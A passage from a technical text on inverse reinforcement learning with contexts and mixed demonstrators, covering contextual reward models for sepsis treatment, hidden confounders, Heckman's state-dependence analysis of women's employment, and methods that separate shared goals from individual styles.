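| Bus | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |

An ambulance has x = (1, 0), which picks out the top row, and a bus has x = (0, 1). A vehicle halfway between them, with x = (0.5, 0.5), gets the weights 0.5, −0.3 and −1. The method can therefore assign a reward to a vehicle with no demonstrations. In medicine, this would allow a model to make a prediction for a new patient at admission. PEMIRL, by contrast, needs at least one demonstration before it can estimate z.

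Fitting uses the feature expectations μ, the average discounted total of each feature under a policy. For a trial W, the loss is the average over x of

max_π xᵀW μₓ^π − xᵀW μₓ^E

where μₓ^E comes from the expert. This is the amount by which the best possible policy would beat the expert if the trial reward were correct. It is zero when the expert's behaviour is optimal. Unlike maximum-entropy IRL, the method assumes that the expert always takes a best action, so it has no temperature α and gives no probability for each recorded action.

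The loss is convex in W, so any local minimum a descent method reaches is also a global minimum. One step works as follows.

1. Take one patient's facts x and recorded trajectory.
2. Find the best policy for that patient under the current W.
3. Subtract the expert's feature totals from that policy's totals.
4. Multiply the differences by the patient's facts, and move W a small distance in the opposite direction.
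5. Rescale W to a fixed length.

If the computed policy leaves a patient's blood pressure low for longer than the clinicians did, the step makes low blood pressure less rewarding for patients with similar facts. The rescaling rules out W = 0, a reward under which every policy is equally good and the loss is zero. It doesn't necessarily rule out a reward that is the same in every state, which also makes every policy equally good. A low loss is therefore not enough to show that a reward is informative, so a modeller also has to test the reward's predictions.

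Adding the recorded facts x to the state, as the Arctic study did, would give the same reward, but the computation would cover every combination of state and facts at once. On a 12-cell grid, Belogolovsky and colleagues found that this approach became slower as the number of contexts grew, while the speed of their own method did not change.

### Predicting treatment for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and clinicians often treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Belogolovsky and colleagues first built a sepsis simulator from hospital records, with a known function from patient facts to rewards. Their method needed far fewer examples than behaviour cloning to generalise to new patients. It also achieved nearly the same value as the expert, though it often chose different actions, since several treatments can be equally good under the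 same reward.

They then used the real treatment records of 14,591 patients. Every four hours, the model predicted which of five dose ranges of vasopressors the clinicians had used. The context consisted of seven facts: gender, age, weight, a score for level of consciousness, a score for other illnesses, whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start, and whether this was a readmission. The team sorted five measurements of the patient's changing condition, including blood pressure and fluid balance, into 5,000 states.

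| Method | Clinicians' doses predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Reward with a neural network map from facts to weights | 83.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 73.1% |
| Reward with the linear map xᵀW | 45.2% |

The team interpret the result as a sign that physicians tailor treatment to these facts. They very likely do, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Behaviour cloning also received the seven facts, so the facts alone cannot explain its 10-point deficit. Judging by the layer sizes, the reward network also has about 350 million weights, over a hundred times as many as the behaviour-cloning network. A similar mismatch in the Arctic study would have made improvement from a more flexible reward look like improvement from the context.

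The study lacks a context-free control, in which the same reward network would receive the same seven values for every patient. If accuracy stayed near 84%, the facts would be adding little. The control would also need to handle the transition rule carefully. The team estimated separate dynamics for five clusters of patients, so part of the benefit of the facts might come from better predictions of how patients respond to treatment, much as the bus groups differed mostly in mileage. The closest result to this control is the team's comparison with two earlier methods, which scored 80% and 79% on similar data but differed in several other ways.

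The poor result for the linear map is no evidence against using patient facts either, because a linear map cannot represent the effect of a fact that matters only above some threshold or only in combination with another. The lack of an entry fixed at 1 among the seven facts may also have lowered the score. Such an entry would have let W store a set of weights common to all patients in one row and use the other rows for adjustments.

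### What clinicians see and the record omits

The experiment treats all clinicians as one expert, so it can show differences between patients but not between clinicians. Even the weights learned for different patients may not represent what clinicians value, because clinicians know things that the model doesn't include.

Suppose that all clinicians treat dangerously low blood pressure in the same way. They give vasopressors to 90% of patients, excluding those who have refused intensive treatment or whose family has, who get none. Under a soft-optimal model with α = 1, treatment is then worth log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 units to the clinicians for any patient without a refusal. If 40% of patients over 80 have a refusal, but only 5% of those under 60, the treatment rates are 54% and 85.5%. When the record leaves out the refusals, fitting the same model gives treatment a value of only log(0.54/0.46)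 ≈ 0.2 units for the older patients and log(0.855/0.145) ≈ 1.8 for the younger ones, which wrongly suggests that clinicians care much less about low blood pressure in older patients.

A recorded covariate such as age can therefore act as a proxy for an unrecorded one, and the reward inferred with a model that has no latent variable can still include a preference that nobody has. The model may predict well in the hospital that supplied the data but badly in a hospital where fewer older patients refuse treatment.

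Researchers can also leave out facts that the hospital recorded. While preparing the data, Belogolovsky and colleagues noticed that clinicians' behaviour seemed random with respect to some measurements. They asked clinicians which measurements were important and kept five. This was a sensible way to keep the number of states manageable, but some of the behaviour that still looks random may be a response to measurements they left out.

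Two checks would help locate the missing information. The first is Rust's test, which here means checking whether the previous dose predicts the next one among patients in the same recorded state. If it does, the state probably omits something that lasts for several hours, although clinicians may also be reluctant to change a dose. The second is to follow clinicians who move between wards and see whether a difference in dosing moves with them, as in the studies of managers who changed firms.

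### Facts that stay constant during an episode

Some facts stay fixed, such as a patient's age during a hospital stay or a ship's size during a voyage. A fact like this usually affects behaviour only if it interacts with something that does change. In xᵀWφ(s), every fact multiplies the state features, so age can change the weight on blood pressure. In Rust's model, the bus group changes the cost per mile and the replacement cost, and both affect the comparison between keeping and replacing an engine.

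The linear reward in the Arctic study had no such interaction, so the vessel facts only added a constant c to each vessel's reward at every step. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, this constant raises V(s) and every Q(s,a) at step t by the same amount, c(H − t). The policy depends only on Q − V, so the constant does not affect it.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues prove this result and then wrongly state that it also holds when an episode ends at an absorbing goal, a destination that the ship never leaves and whose value is zero. A ship that arrives after n moves collects the constant only n times, so the total depends on the length of the route.

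Take a ship that must choose between a route of two moves and a route of three, with no other rewards. The constant adds 2c to the value of the short route and 3c to that of the long one. With α = 1 and no discounting, as in the study's linear model, the ship chooses the short route with probability

exp(2c) / (exp(2c) + exp(3c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(c))

This is 50% when c = 0, 73% when c = −1 and 27% when c = 1. A negative constant penalises each move and so favours short routes, while a positive one rewards the ship for continuing to sail.

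Even a small constant can matter on a long voyage. With c = 0.01, a route that lasts until the study's 512-step limit collects 4.27 more units from the constant than one that arrives after 85 moves, the length of an average test voyage. This multiplies the odds of the longer route relative to the shorter one by about 70.

The error is easier to see using the family of equivalent rewards that Cao and colleagues described. Adding the same number to the value of every state changes the reward by a constant and leaves the policy unchanged. But the goal is also a state, and the modeller cannot add the number there because the goal's value is fixed at zero. The constant would cancel out if the ship kept collecting it at the destination until step 512.

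The study's results suggest that the exception matters in practice. In the feature-hiding experiment, which left PEMIRL as far behind AIRL as before, removing the nine vessel facts lowered the linear model's score from −1.757 to −1.896 nats per decision, a 13% fall in the typical probability of the actual move. If the constants cancelled, the score should have changed very little. Fitting adjusts each weight by the gap between recorded and predicted feature totals. For a fact that stays constant throughout a voyage, this gap is the fact's value times the difference between the recorded and predicted voyage lengths. When all voyages have the same length, the adjustment is zero and the facts have no effect on the fit.

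The score might have fallen because of some other detail of the training rather than voyage length. Refitting both versions of the linear model with the constant still added to the reward after arrival would test this directly. If removing the vessel facts then made no difference, the absorbing goal would be the explanation.

Even so, a simple sum of features cannot penalise ice more heavily for a large ship, but it can make a large ship favour a shorter route, which may happen to avoid the ice. The same ambiguity can affect a latent context wherever behaviour determines when an episode ends. In intensive care, for example, a constant for each clinician could encode a tendency towards longer or shorter stays, even if all the clinicians weighed blood pressure and the risks of treatment the same way.

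## Work histories: lasting differences between people or effects of their past

In Rust's bus data, last month's decision helped predict this month's even after he accounted for mileage, and he suggested that some buses might differ in lasting ways. But an earlier decision can also predict a later one because it changed the decision-maker's situation. For example, people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. This may be because some people are always more willing or able to work than others, or because a year of work itself raises the chance of another, perhaps by improving a person's skills. Economists call the second possibility state dependence.

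The two explanations lead to different predictions. Heckman (1981) points out in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* that if unemployment itself makes later unemployment more likely, a temporary policy that gets people into work will lower unemployment for years. If past unemployment only reveals who was prone to it, the benefit will end when the policy does.

### Four kinds of urn

Heckman illustrates the problem with urns of red and black balls. Each person has an urn, draws one ball a year, and puts it back. A red ball means a year in work.

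| Urns | What happens to them | Does past work predict later work? | Does past work affect later work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Everyone has the same mix, which never changes | No | No |
| Different | Each person has their own mix, which never changes | Yes | No |
| Reinforced | Everyone starts with the same mix, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls | Yes | Yes |
| Drifting | Everyone starts with the same mix, and random balls replace some of the contents each year, whatever the person drew | Yes, but less as time passes | No |

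The different urns represent a latent context for each person, and the drifting urns represent unrecorded circumstances that change slowly, such as a relative's illness.

### The order of working years

Suppose that a person works each year with a fixed probability p, and that past work has no effect. The probability of a particular three-year history with k working years is then

pᵏ(1 − p)³⁻ᵏ

If a person has the same probability p of working each year, independently of other years, the probability of their work history depends on how many years they worked but not on which ones. If 1 marks a year of work and 0 a year without work, the histories 100, 010 and 001 each have probability p(1 − p)². They are also equally common in a population where p varies from person to person, whatever the distribution of p.

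In a reinforced urn, the probability of a sequence depends on the order of the draws. Suppose everyone starts with one red and one black ball, and each red draw adds one red ball. Writing 1 for a red draw and 0 for a black one, the probabilities are 1/18 for 100, 1/12 for 010 and 1/8 for 001. An early red draw makes later black draws less likely.

Heckman published the histories of two groups of married women for 1968 to 1970, which are enough to try the test. These are the women who worked in one or two of the three years:

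| History | Women aged 30–44 | Women aged 45–59 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 4 |
| 010 | 4 | 5 |
| 001 | 16 | 5 |
| 110 | 24 | 8 |
| 101 | 5 | 1 |
| 011 | 20 | 10 |

If each woman had a fixed probability of working each year, the order of her working years would carry no information. About 11 of the younger women would then have each history with one year of work, and about 16 would have each history with two. A chi-squared test gives 19.3 with 4 degrees of freedom (p = 0.0007), so fixed probabilities do not explain the younger women's histories. For the older women the p-value is 0.13, but only 33 of them changed status, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

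Changing circumstances can also make order matter. If 1969 had been a good year for everyone, 101 would be rare but 010 would be common. Both are rare among the younger women, so a change that pushed everyone in the same direction cannot explain the pattern. But personal circumstances that last a year or two, as in the drifting urns, would produce it by grouping working years. The test therefore rejects fixed probabilities but does not establish state dependence.

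The test can also miss state dependence completely. Suppose we start with one red and one black ball, and each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. Past draws now strongly affect later ones, but 100, 010 and 001 all have probability 1/12. Every history has the same probability as it would in a population where p is fixed for each person and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Heckman notes that these two cases cannot be distinguished even with records of individual histories.

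### Married women's employment

Heckman's own analysis used a model that allows for recorded facts, past work and unmeasured differences together. Woman i works in year t if the following sum is positive:

V(i,t) = Z(i,t)β + δ × (years worked so far in the sample) + ε(i,t)

Z contains recorded facts such as education, children, other family income and local unemployment, as well as a prediction of how much the woman had worked before 1968. ε contains everything unmeasured and can be correlated from year to year. The coefficient δ measures state dependence in standard deviations of ε.

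The data came from the Michigan Panel Survey of Income Dynamics. Heckman included 332 women who were aged 30–44 in 1968 and 198 who were aged 45–59 that year. All were white and married to the same husband throughout seven years of the survey. A woman counted as working if she did any paid work during the year.

| Assumption about ε | Estimated δ, ages 30–44 | Estimated δ, ages 45–59 |
|---|---|---|
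| Independent from year to year | 1.14 | 1.46 |
| Correlated, with the correlation fading over time | 0.12 | 0.27 |

If an older woman has an even chance of working, an extra year of past work would raise that chance to 93% if δ is 1.46, but only to 61% if δ is 0.27. Heckman's most flexible model gives a δ of 0.14, about a tenth of the 1.46 from the model that ignores lasting differences between women.

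He concluded that past work affects the older women but found no evidence that it affects the younger ones. The finding for the older women is tentative because the estimate of 0.27 has a t-statistic of only 1.5, although a likelihood-ratio test rejects zero at the 5% level. If the variance of ε can change from year to year, the test rejects zero only at the 10% level.

The younger women's work histories clearly failed the order test, yet they show little state dependence in Heckman's model. Unmeasured circumstances that fade over time can explain why the women's working years cluster together.

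Forecasts were also much worse when a model ignored lasting differences. Heckman used several models to predict the older women's histories for 1971 to 1973 and measured the errors with a goodness-of-fit statistic, where lower is better. A model with lasting differences but no effect of recent work scored 66, and one with neither scored 222. The model that included past work but ignored lasting differences scored 4,419, so past work is evidently a poor substitute for those differences, even though it partly reflects them.

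Real state dependence can arise without any change in what a person wants. Using a larger sample of 672 women, Heckman estimated that 49% of the effect of past work came from higher wages. The rest could come from the cost of finding a job, skills used at home, or a change in preferences. The 49% estimate assumes that local unemployment affects women's employment only through wages, which he admits is easy to challenge.

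The whole analysis also depends on Heckman's untested assumption that past choices do not change the unmeasured variables. If women receive unrecorded training at work, it becomes part of ε. The model may then treat an effect of past work as a difference between women.

### Errors in the record

Keane and Sauer (2007), in *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply*, showed that a few mistakes in the data can change the answer. They used records of 1,812 married women from 1979 to 1985, which Dean Hyslop had analysed in 1999. Hyslop's model included permanent differences between women, temporary influences that can carry over from year to year, and an effect of having worked the previous year. Keane and Sauer also allowed for errors in the survey's record of whether a woman was employed.

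| | Hyslop's model | With recording errors |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent share of unmeasured variation | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Effect of working last year | 1.04 | 0.73 |
| Year-to-year correlation of temporary influences | −0.21 | 0.62 |

They estimated that the survey recorded 1.5% of working women as not working, and 6.4% of non-working women as working. If the 1.5% errors were independent, about one in ten women who worked in all seven years would have at least one false gap. Each false gap looks like a woman leaving work and then returning, which makes permanent differences between women look weaker than they are.

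Allowing for errors also revealed a link that Hyslop had not detected between women's unmeasured inclination to work and their number of children. More generally, a model that wrongly treats a latent variable as unrelated to the recorded facts may attribute the variable's influence to those facts.

Keane and Sauer's estimates differ from Heckman's in how long unmeasured differences last, but three years of data could hardly have revealed this, because a permanent trait and a slowly changing circumstance can look almost the same in a short record. Keane and Sauer's figures imply that a woman's unmeasured influences have a correlation of 0.92 after one year and 0.86 after two, close to Heckman's estimates of 0.92 and 0.85. After six years, Keane and Sauer's figures imply 0.79, while Heckman's fading process would give 0.59.

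### Records that begin in the middle

By 1968, the older women in Heckman's sample had already worked for an average of 11 years. The initial-conditions problem arises if past work affects later work, because a woman's status in the first recorded year then depends on both her lasting inclination to work and earlier years missing from the data.

Suppose that half of a population works in 90% of years and the other half in 10%, and that working in one year has no effect on later work. Of the people working in the first recorded year, 90% belong to the group that usually works. The next year, 82% of those first-year workers will be in work, compared with 18% of everyone else. Suppose a modeller allows for both groups but assumes that work in the first recorded year is unrelated to group membership. Under that assumption, both rates would be 50% if past work had no effect, so the modeller can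 only attribute the gap to having worked.

A full solution would require each person's entire history. In his 1981 study, Heckman instead predicted earlier work experience from facts such as education and family background. Keane and Sauer used another of his approximations, which gives the first recorded year its own equation and allows the unmeasured factors in that year to correlate with those in later years. They estimated this correlation at 0.84, whereas a modeller who treats the first year as given assumes it is zero.

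The same problem can arise in IRL. PEMIRL assumes that starting conditions do not depend on the context, which holds in a simulated maze if the experimenter chooses the starting point at random. In intensive care, though, a patient's condition at the start of the record may reflect hours of earlier treatment, including decisions by the clinicians whose preferences the modeller wants to infer.

### When history looks like a preference

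In an invented population, everyone has the same reward. Each person has an even chance of working in the first year, and in each later year keeps the previous year's status with probability 0.9. If the state includes last year's status, one shared reward explains this behaviour. With α = 1, keeping the same status is worth 2.2 units more than changing it.

If the state omits last year's work status, a context inferred from five years of someone's record will divide the population into people who like working and people who dislike it. A modeller can distinguish this spurious division from a real difference by checking whether people keep doing what they mostly did in those five years. In the comparison population below, half the people work in 90% of years and half in 10%, and past work has no effect.

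| Years checked | Match when people are alike but tend to keep their status | Match when people differ permanently |
|---|---|---|
| The same five years | 90% | 90% |
| The next five years | 69% | 89% |
| Five years, after a ten-year gap | 52% | 89% |

Checking the model on the same five years can't show whether people's preferences differ. Even the next five years can mislead, because 69% is still better than chance, and a suitably cautious latent-context model would improve held-out log-likelihood even though nobody's preferences differ. The modeller can detect the mistake from the decline over time. A separate trajectory is therefore most useful when the process starts afresh before it, as it might on a new voyage, or when enough time has passed that earlier choices no longer matter.

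No gap will reveal an unrecorded circumstance that lasts as long as the data, such as living far from any employer. The same is true of the two drivers who keep their shifts for years.

A variant of the order test can check whether a fixed context is enough. Kasy (2011), in *A nonparametric test for path dependence in discrete panel data*, lets each person have their own fixed probabilities of moving between states, so their next state may depend on the current one but not on earlier ones. Histories are then equally likely if they start in the same state and contain the same transitions, in any order. For example, 1011 and 1101 both start in work and contain one exit, one return and one year of staying in work. The test needs at least four periods, because no two different three-period histories meet both conditions.

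An IRL model with a policy π(a|s,z) makes the same prediction if the policy, the transition rule and each demonstrator's z stay constant. When the test rejects this prediction, a fixed context with any number of dimensions cannot fully explain the behaviour. Kasy applied the test to about 156,000 employment histories from 13 European countries between 1995 and 2001. It rejected the prediction at the 5% level in every country, and also when he added the previous year's status to the state.

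Kasy's test assumes constant conditions, so a rejection could reflect a changing economy as well as an effect of the past. He notes that transition probabilities that change freely over time can explain any set of histories without state dependence. The test would also be hard to use on the Arctic ships, because there are so many cells that few voyages would share the same transitions. Merging cells would not solve this, since merging can make history matter even if the original process depended only on the current cell. For those ships, the sequence models' strong predictions are a more practical sign that history matters.

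### Testing whether individual differences stay constant

Bartolucci, Belotti and Peracchi (2014), in *Testing for time-invariant unobserved heterogeneity in generalized linear models for panel data*, test the constancy of individual differences by estimating the effect of a recorded fact in two ways. In the simplest version, the outcome is

y(i,t) = αᵢ + βx(i,t) + ε(i,t)

where x is a recorded fact that changes over time and αᵢ is a constant for each person (unrelated to the temperature α). One estimate of β compares each observation with the person's average over all periods. The other uses changes between neighbouring periods. Both remove αᵢ if it is constant, so in a large sample they should agree. If αᵢ drifts and is related to x, both are generally wrong, but by different amounts.

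The test statistic is the squared difference between the estimates, divided by the estimated variance of that difference. With one recorded fact, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when αᵢ is constant. With several facts, the statistic combines their differences and has one degree of freedom per fact.

For yes-or-no choices, the method uses the same principle as the order test. In a logit model, given the number of times a person chose "yes", the probability of each order of choices depends on the recorded facts that change over time but not on αᵢ. One estimate conditions on the person's total over all periods, and the other on the totals for pairs of neighbouring periods.

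Short records make the test weak. Suppose αᵢ has a correlation of 0.9 from one period to the next and 0.5 with x, and all variables have a variance of 1. According to Bartolucci and colleagues' formulas, the estimate from neighbouring periods is too high by 0.065, however long the record is. The estimate based on the person's average is too high by 0.083 with three periods and by 0.183 with ten. The gap between the estimates is therefore over six times as large with ten periods as with three. With two periods the estimates are identical, so the test has no power.

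Bartolucci and colleagues applied the test to 4,094 older Americans who rated their own health in ten survey waves between 1992 and 2010. Because each person gave repeated ratings, the team could separate lasting differences between people from changing ones. The test rejected constant individual effects at the 1% level, and a model with changing effects estimated a correlation of about 0.94 between neighbouring waves. Differences in how people rated their health therefore persisted across waves but changed over time.

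A rejection does not identify what changed, because the estimates can also diverge when the model omits a changing circumstance or has the wrong form, for instance by leaving out an effect of past choices. When demonstrators in IRL plan ahead, a context can change the value of future states as well as the current choice, which a single constant per person cannot represent. The test is therefore best suited to choices with no later consequences.

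## Table tennis and mixed-skill demonstrators: one goal with different styles, skills and horizons

Two people can behave differently for years while wanting the same thing. Two table tennis players may both want to win the point, although one prefers to slice the ball and the other to hit it with topspin. One of them may also be more accurate, or think further ahead in the rally. Learning a separate reward for each player would make no use of what they have in common, while learning a single reward would treat their styles as noise.

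Several methods assume that all the demonstrators share a goal but can differ in style, skill or planning horizon. Everyone's data then helps to estimate the goal, which is usually the part a robot needs. But recorded behaviour reflects both goal and style, so each method needs an assumption about which differences to leave out of the goal.

### A task reward plus a strategy reward

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, divided the reward into two parts. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives strategy i the reward

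Rᵢ(s,a) = R₀(s,a) + wᵢSᵢ(s,a)

R₀ is the task reward, shared by every strategy. Sᵢ is the strategy reward, and the weight wᵢ sets how much it counts. MSRD runs adversarial IRL for each strategy, with a separate policy and with Rᵢ as the reward in the discriminator. MSRD therefore trains R₀ on all the demonstrations, but each Sᵢ only on those from its own strategy.

The total rewards do not determine the split between R₀ and the strategy rewards, because subtracting any function from R₀ and adding it to every wᵢSᵢ leaves all the totals unchanged. MSRD penalizes the size of the strategy rewards, which favors putting whatever the strategies share into R₀.

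Suppose the total rewards for some action are 5, 5 and 2 under three strategies, and all the weights are 1. If the penalty is the sum of the squared strategy rewards, it is smallest when the task reward is 4 and the strategy rewards are +1, +1 and −2. Adding a fourth strategy with a total of 2 would lower the task reward to 3.5. The task reward is therefore a kind of average over the strategies in the dataset, and an action that most of them happen to favour will look like part of the task.

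Chen and colleagues gave MSRD a label for the strategy used in each demonstration. MSRD is therefore a case of r(s,x), where x is a recorded label, rather than a latent-context model. Without labels, a modeller would first have to cluster the demonstrations.

They tested MSRD on two simulated robots, a cart that balances a pendulum, and a one-legged hopper that has to move forwards. The demonstrators were policies trained on the true task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. This produced 20 ways of balancing the pendulum, most of them at different angles, and two ways of moving the hopper, hopping and crawling. The table gives the correlation between the learned and true task rewards over trajectories of varying quality.

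| | Pendulum | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| MSRD's task reward | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| Adversarial IRL, one reward for all strategies | 0.51 | 0.89 |

The gain is large for the pendulum, where the single reward had included habits of particular strategies. MSRD recovered the strategy rewards less well. On the pendulum, the recovered strategy rewards had an average correlation of 0.779 with the true ones, compared with 0.635 when adversarial IRL learned a separate reward for each strategy. The reported p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would not reach the 5% level. The simulations also suit the method unusually well, because the demonstrators maximised a task reward plus a strategy reward.

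### Ten people and a robot arm

In the table tennis experiment, ten graduate students moved a robot's arm by hand to teach it to return balls. Each student watched a video tutorial for each stroke, practised, and then demonstrated a push, a slice and a topspin shot on both the forehand and the backhand. The researchers kept three successful recordings of each combination.

After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90% successfully. The true reward is unknown, so Chen and colleagues checked the task reward indirectly. They took nine demonstrations in which the ball landed in bounds and altered the recordings so that the return appeared to fail. The average task reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, and the reported test statistic implies that it fell in all nine cases.

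This is decent evidence that the task reward identifies successful returns. It is much weaker evidence for the split between task and strategy, because the experiment did not compare that split with a single reward for all strokes.

The experiment also doesn't show that people differ in style. Every student performed every stroke on instruction, so the strategy label records which stroke the experimenters asked for, not a trait of the student. The published results compare strokes rather than students, but the design would suit a search for personal differences because ten people performed the same strokes under the same conditions. A researcher could add each student's identity to the model and test whether it improves predictions on that student's other recordings of the same stroke.

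### Demonstrators who play badly

MSRD assumes that every demonstrator is close to optimal at the task. When they are not, it can infer that poor play is part of the goal. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) extends the approach to imperfect demonstrators with a three-stage method called REPRESENT.

1. For each strategy, learn an initial reward and policy with a version of adversarial IRL.
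2. Add increasing amounts of random noise to that policy, record the resulting trajectories, and fit a smooth curve of performance against noise.
3. Train a task reward and strategy rewards together so that their sum over a trajectory matches the curve. Penalise large strategy rewards, as in MSRD, but also encourage each strategy's reward to separate its own demonstrations from the others.

The noise produces a series of trajectories that get steadily worse, which the demonstrations don't provide. A reward that explains this decline may also indicate how to do better than the demonstrator.

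Xue and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with two strategies each. They made the demonstrators imperfect by stopping their training early.

| Correlation of learned and true task reward | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPRESENT | 0.949 | 0.929 | 0.999 |
| MSRD | 0.551 | 0.709 | −0.303 |

A policy trained on REPRESENT's task reward also beat the demonstrations, scoring 3,540 on the half-cheetah against their average of 1,208, and 1,692 on the hopper against 1,393. The penalty on strategy rewards defines the shared part of the reward, but it did not give the best task score on the hopper. Removing it raised that score to 1,785, though it lowered the scores for both strategies.

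Random noise models occasional clumsiness well but models consistent mistakes poorly. If a demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, adding noise will disrupt the mistake along with everything else, and the method may treat the mistake as part of good performance. REPRESENT also assumes that each demonstrator uses one known strategy. In the experiments, each strategy had a single source, so the data could not separate style from the demonstrator's skill. Separating them would require several people of different ability for each strategy.

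### A bias and a precision for each demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, modelled skill directly. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i two personal parameters. The bias εᵢ is the gap between the reward this person pursues and the true one, and the precision βᵢ measures how reliably they choose the better action. Precision is the inverse of the temperature, 1/α. With a true reward θᵀφ(s,a), where φ lists the features and θ their weights, demonstrator i follows the soft-optimal policy for

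uᵢᵀφ(s,a), with uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + εᵢ)

at a temperature of 1. Fitting adjusts εᵢ to match demonstrator i's feature totals. It adjusts θ to match everyone's, with more weight on the demonstrators it considers precise.

In a grid world with five demonstrators, IRLEED's policies scored on average 30.3% better than those from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL across 121 combinations of average precision and typical bias. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased, which makes sense because a model that allows only for random errors cannot explain consistent ones.

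But behaviour depends on the three parameters only through uᵢ. Suppose the features are speed and safety, and the data show that u₁ = (4, 2) and u₂ = (1, 2). All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Goal θ (speed, safety) | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2) | Bias (1.5, 0), precision 1 | Bias (−1.5, 0), precision 1 |
| (2, 1) | No bias, precision 2 | Bias (−1, 1), precision 1 |
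| (1, 2) | Bias (3, 0), precision 1 | No bias, precision 1 |

Demonstrator 1 is the expert in the middle row, and demonstrator 2 is the expert in the bottom row. Their behaviour gives no reason to prefer either row. Penalising the squared size of the biases would select the middle row from the three, but only because its biases happen to be smallest.

Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many best-fitting solutions, so they don't guarantee that IRLEED will recover it. They also note that without regularisation, IRLEED could set the shared reward to zero and attribute all of the demonstrators' behaviour to their biases. In the grid world, they drew each demonstrator's bias at random from around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. If all five demonstrators had shared a bias, IRLEED could not have distinguished it from the shared reward.

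If the model allows each demonstrator any bias, no behaviour can contradict the assumption that they share a goal. Testing that assumption against data therefore requires holding some part of the model fixed.

### Equations for a common reward

Suppose that each demonstrator acts soft-optimally, and that the modeller knows their temperatures αᵢ, discount factors γᵢ and transition rules Tᵢ. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives each demonstrator's reward in terms of the policy πᵢ and an unknown value function Vᵢ. If two demonstrators share a reward, the formula must give the same result for both, for every state and action:

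α₁ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = α₂ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

With |S| states and |A| actions, this is a set of |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, the values of V₁ and V₂. One combination of the unknowns is always free. Adding c/(1 − γ₁) to every V₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to every V₂ raises the reward by c everywhere and keeps the two sides equal. The equations can therefore determine at most 2|S| − 1 quantities, which leaves at least

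|S||A| − 2|S| + 1

conditions that the two policies must satisfy by themselves. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations and at least 201 such conditions. Two people with unrelated rewards would almost never satisfy them all by accident, so with three or more actions a common reward generally exists only if the demonstrators really share one. With two actions, the count guarantees only a single condition, however many states there are, and many pairs of different rewards could slip through.

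The same equations explain Cao and colleagues' result that differences between demonstrators can identify a reward they share. When the solution is unique apart from c, so is the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states this requirement as a rank condition on the coefficient matrix. The transition rules or discount factors must differ enough for the equations to determine all 2|S| − 1 quantities.

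That result assumes the common reward, whereas the test uses the leftover equations to check it. A researcher who wants to be sure the reward is common can observe one person in two environments, such as the same player facing two opponents who return topspin shots differently. If the equations then fail, the assumed α, γ or T is likely wrong, since the player's reward has probably not changed.

### Three table tennis players

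An invented rally shows how the equations work. A player is either defending or attacking. A push always leaves the player defending at the next stroke, a slice leaves the player equally likely to be defending or attacking, and topspin always leaves the player attacking. Each player uses the same mix of strokes when defending as when attacking.

| | Push | Slice | Topspin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of attacking next | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
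| Player A | 10.4% | 38.1% | 51.5% |
| Player B | 33.1% | 44.7% | 22.2% |
| Player C | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| log(A's share / B's share) | −1.16 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| log(A's share / C's share) | −0.65 | −0.45 | 0.95 |

Start with A and B, and assume that both have α = 1. They face the same transition rule T, so their equations become

log π_A(a|s) − log π_B(a|s) = V_B(s) − V_A(s) + Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [γ_A V_A(s′) − γ_B V_B(s′)]

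Within one position, the right-hand side depends on the stroke only through the chance of attacking next. That chance rises by equal steps from push to slice to topspin, so the log ratio must also rise by equal steps. It goes from −1.16 to −0.16 to 0.84, two steps of 1.00, so A and B pass.

If the players' discount factors were equal, no common reward could explain both players, because two players with the same reward, T, α and γ must have identical policies. If γ is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, the total rise of 2.00 equals (0.9 − 0.4) times the extra value of attacking, so that extra value is 4. The common reward is 4 units higher for each stroke played while attacking, and 2 units higher for a push than for a topspin shot in either position, perhaps because a push is safer. Player A plays more topspin because A cares more about the next stroke.

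Players A and C fail the test because their log ratio rises by 0.20 and then by 1.40, and no choice of discount factors can make those steps equal. If α is the same for both, they must have different rewards. One explanation is that C has the reward A and B share, plus 0.6 units for every slice, and a discount factor of 0.5.

Real percentages are only estimates, so the steps would never match exactly. With 100 independent strokes from each player, the gap of 1.20 between the steps for A and C would have a standard error of about 0.6, so 100 strokes are barely enough to detect it. In a larger problem, the modeller could fit a common reward and separate rewards, then compare them with the likelihood-ratio test that Rust used for the bus groups. The test's degrees of freedom equal the number of conditions that the common reward imposes.

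### What happens when α or γ is unknown

If we don't know how far ahead A and B look, the steps between their log ratios are still equal, so they still pass, but we can no longer determine the size of the reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, attacking would have to be worth 20 units more than defending instead of 4, and a push 16.4 units more than topspin instead of 2. That reward also reproduces every percentage for A and B in the table.

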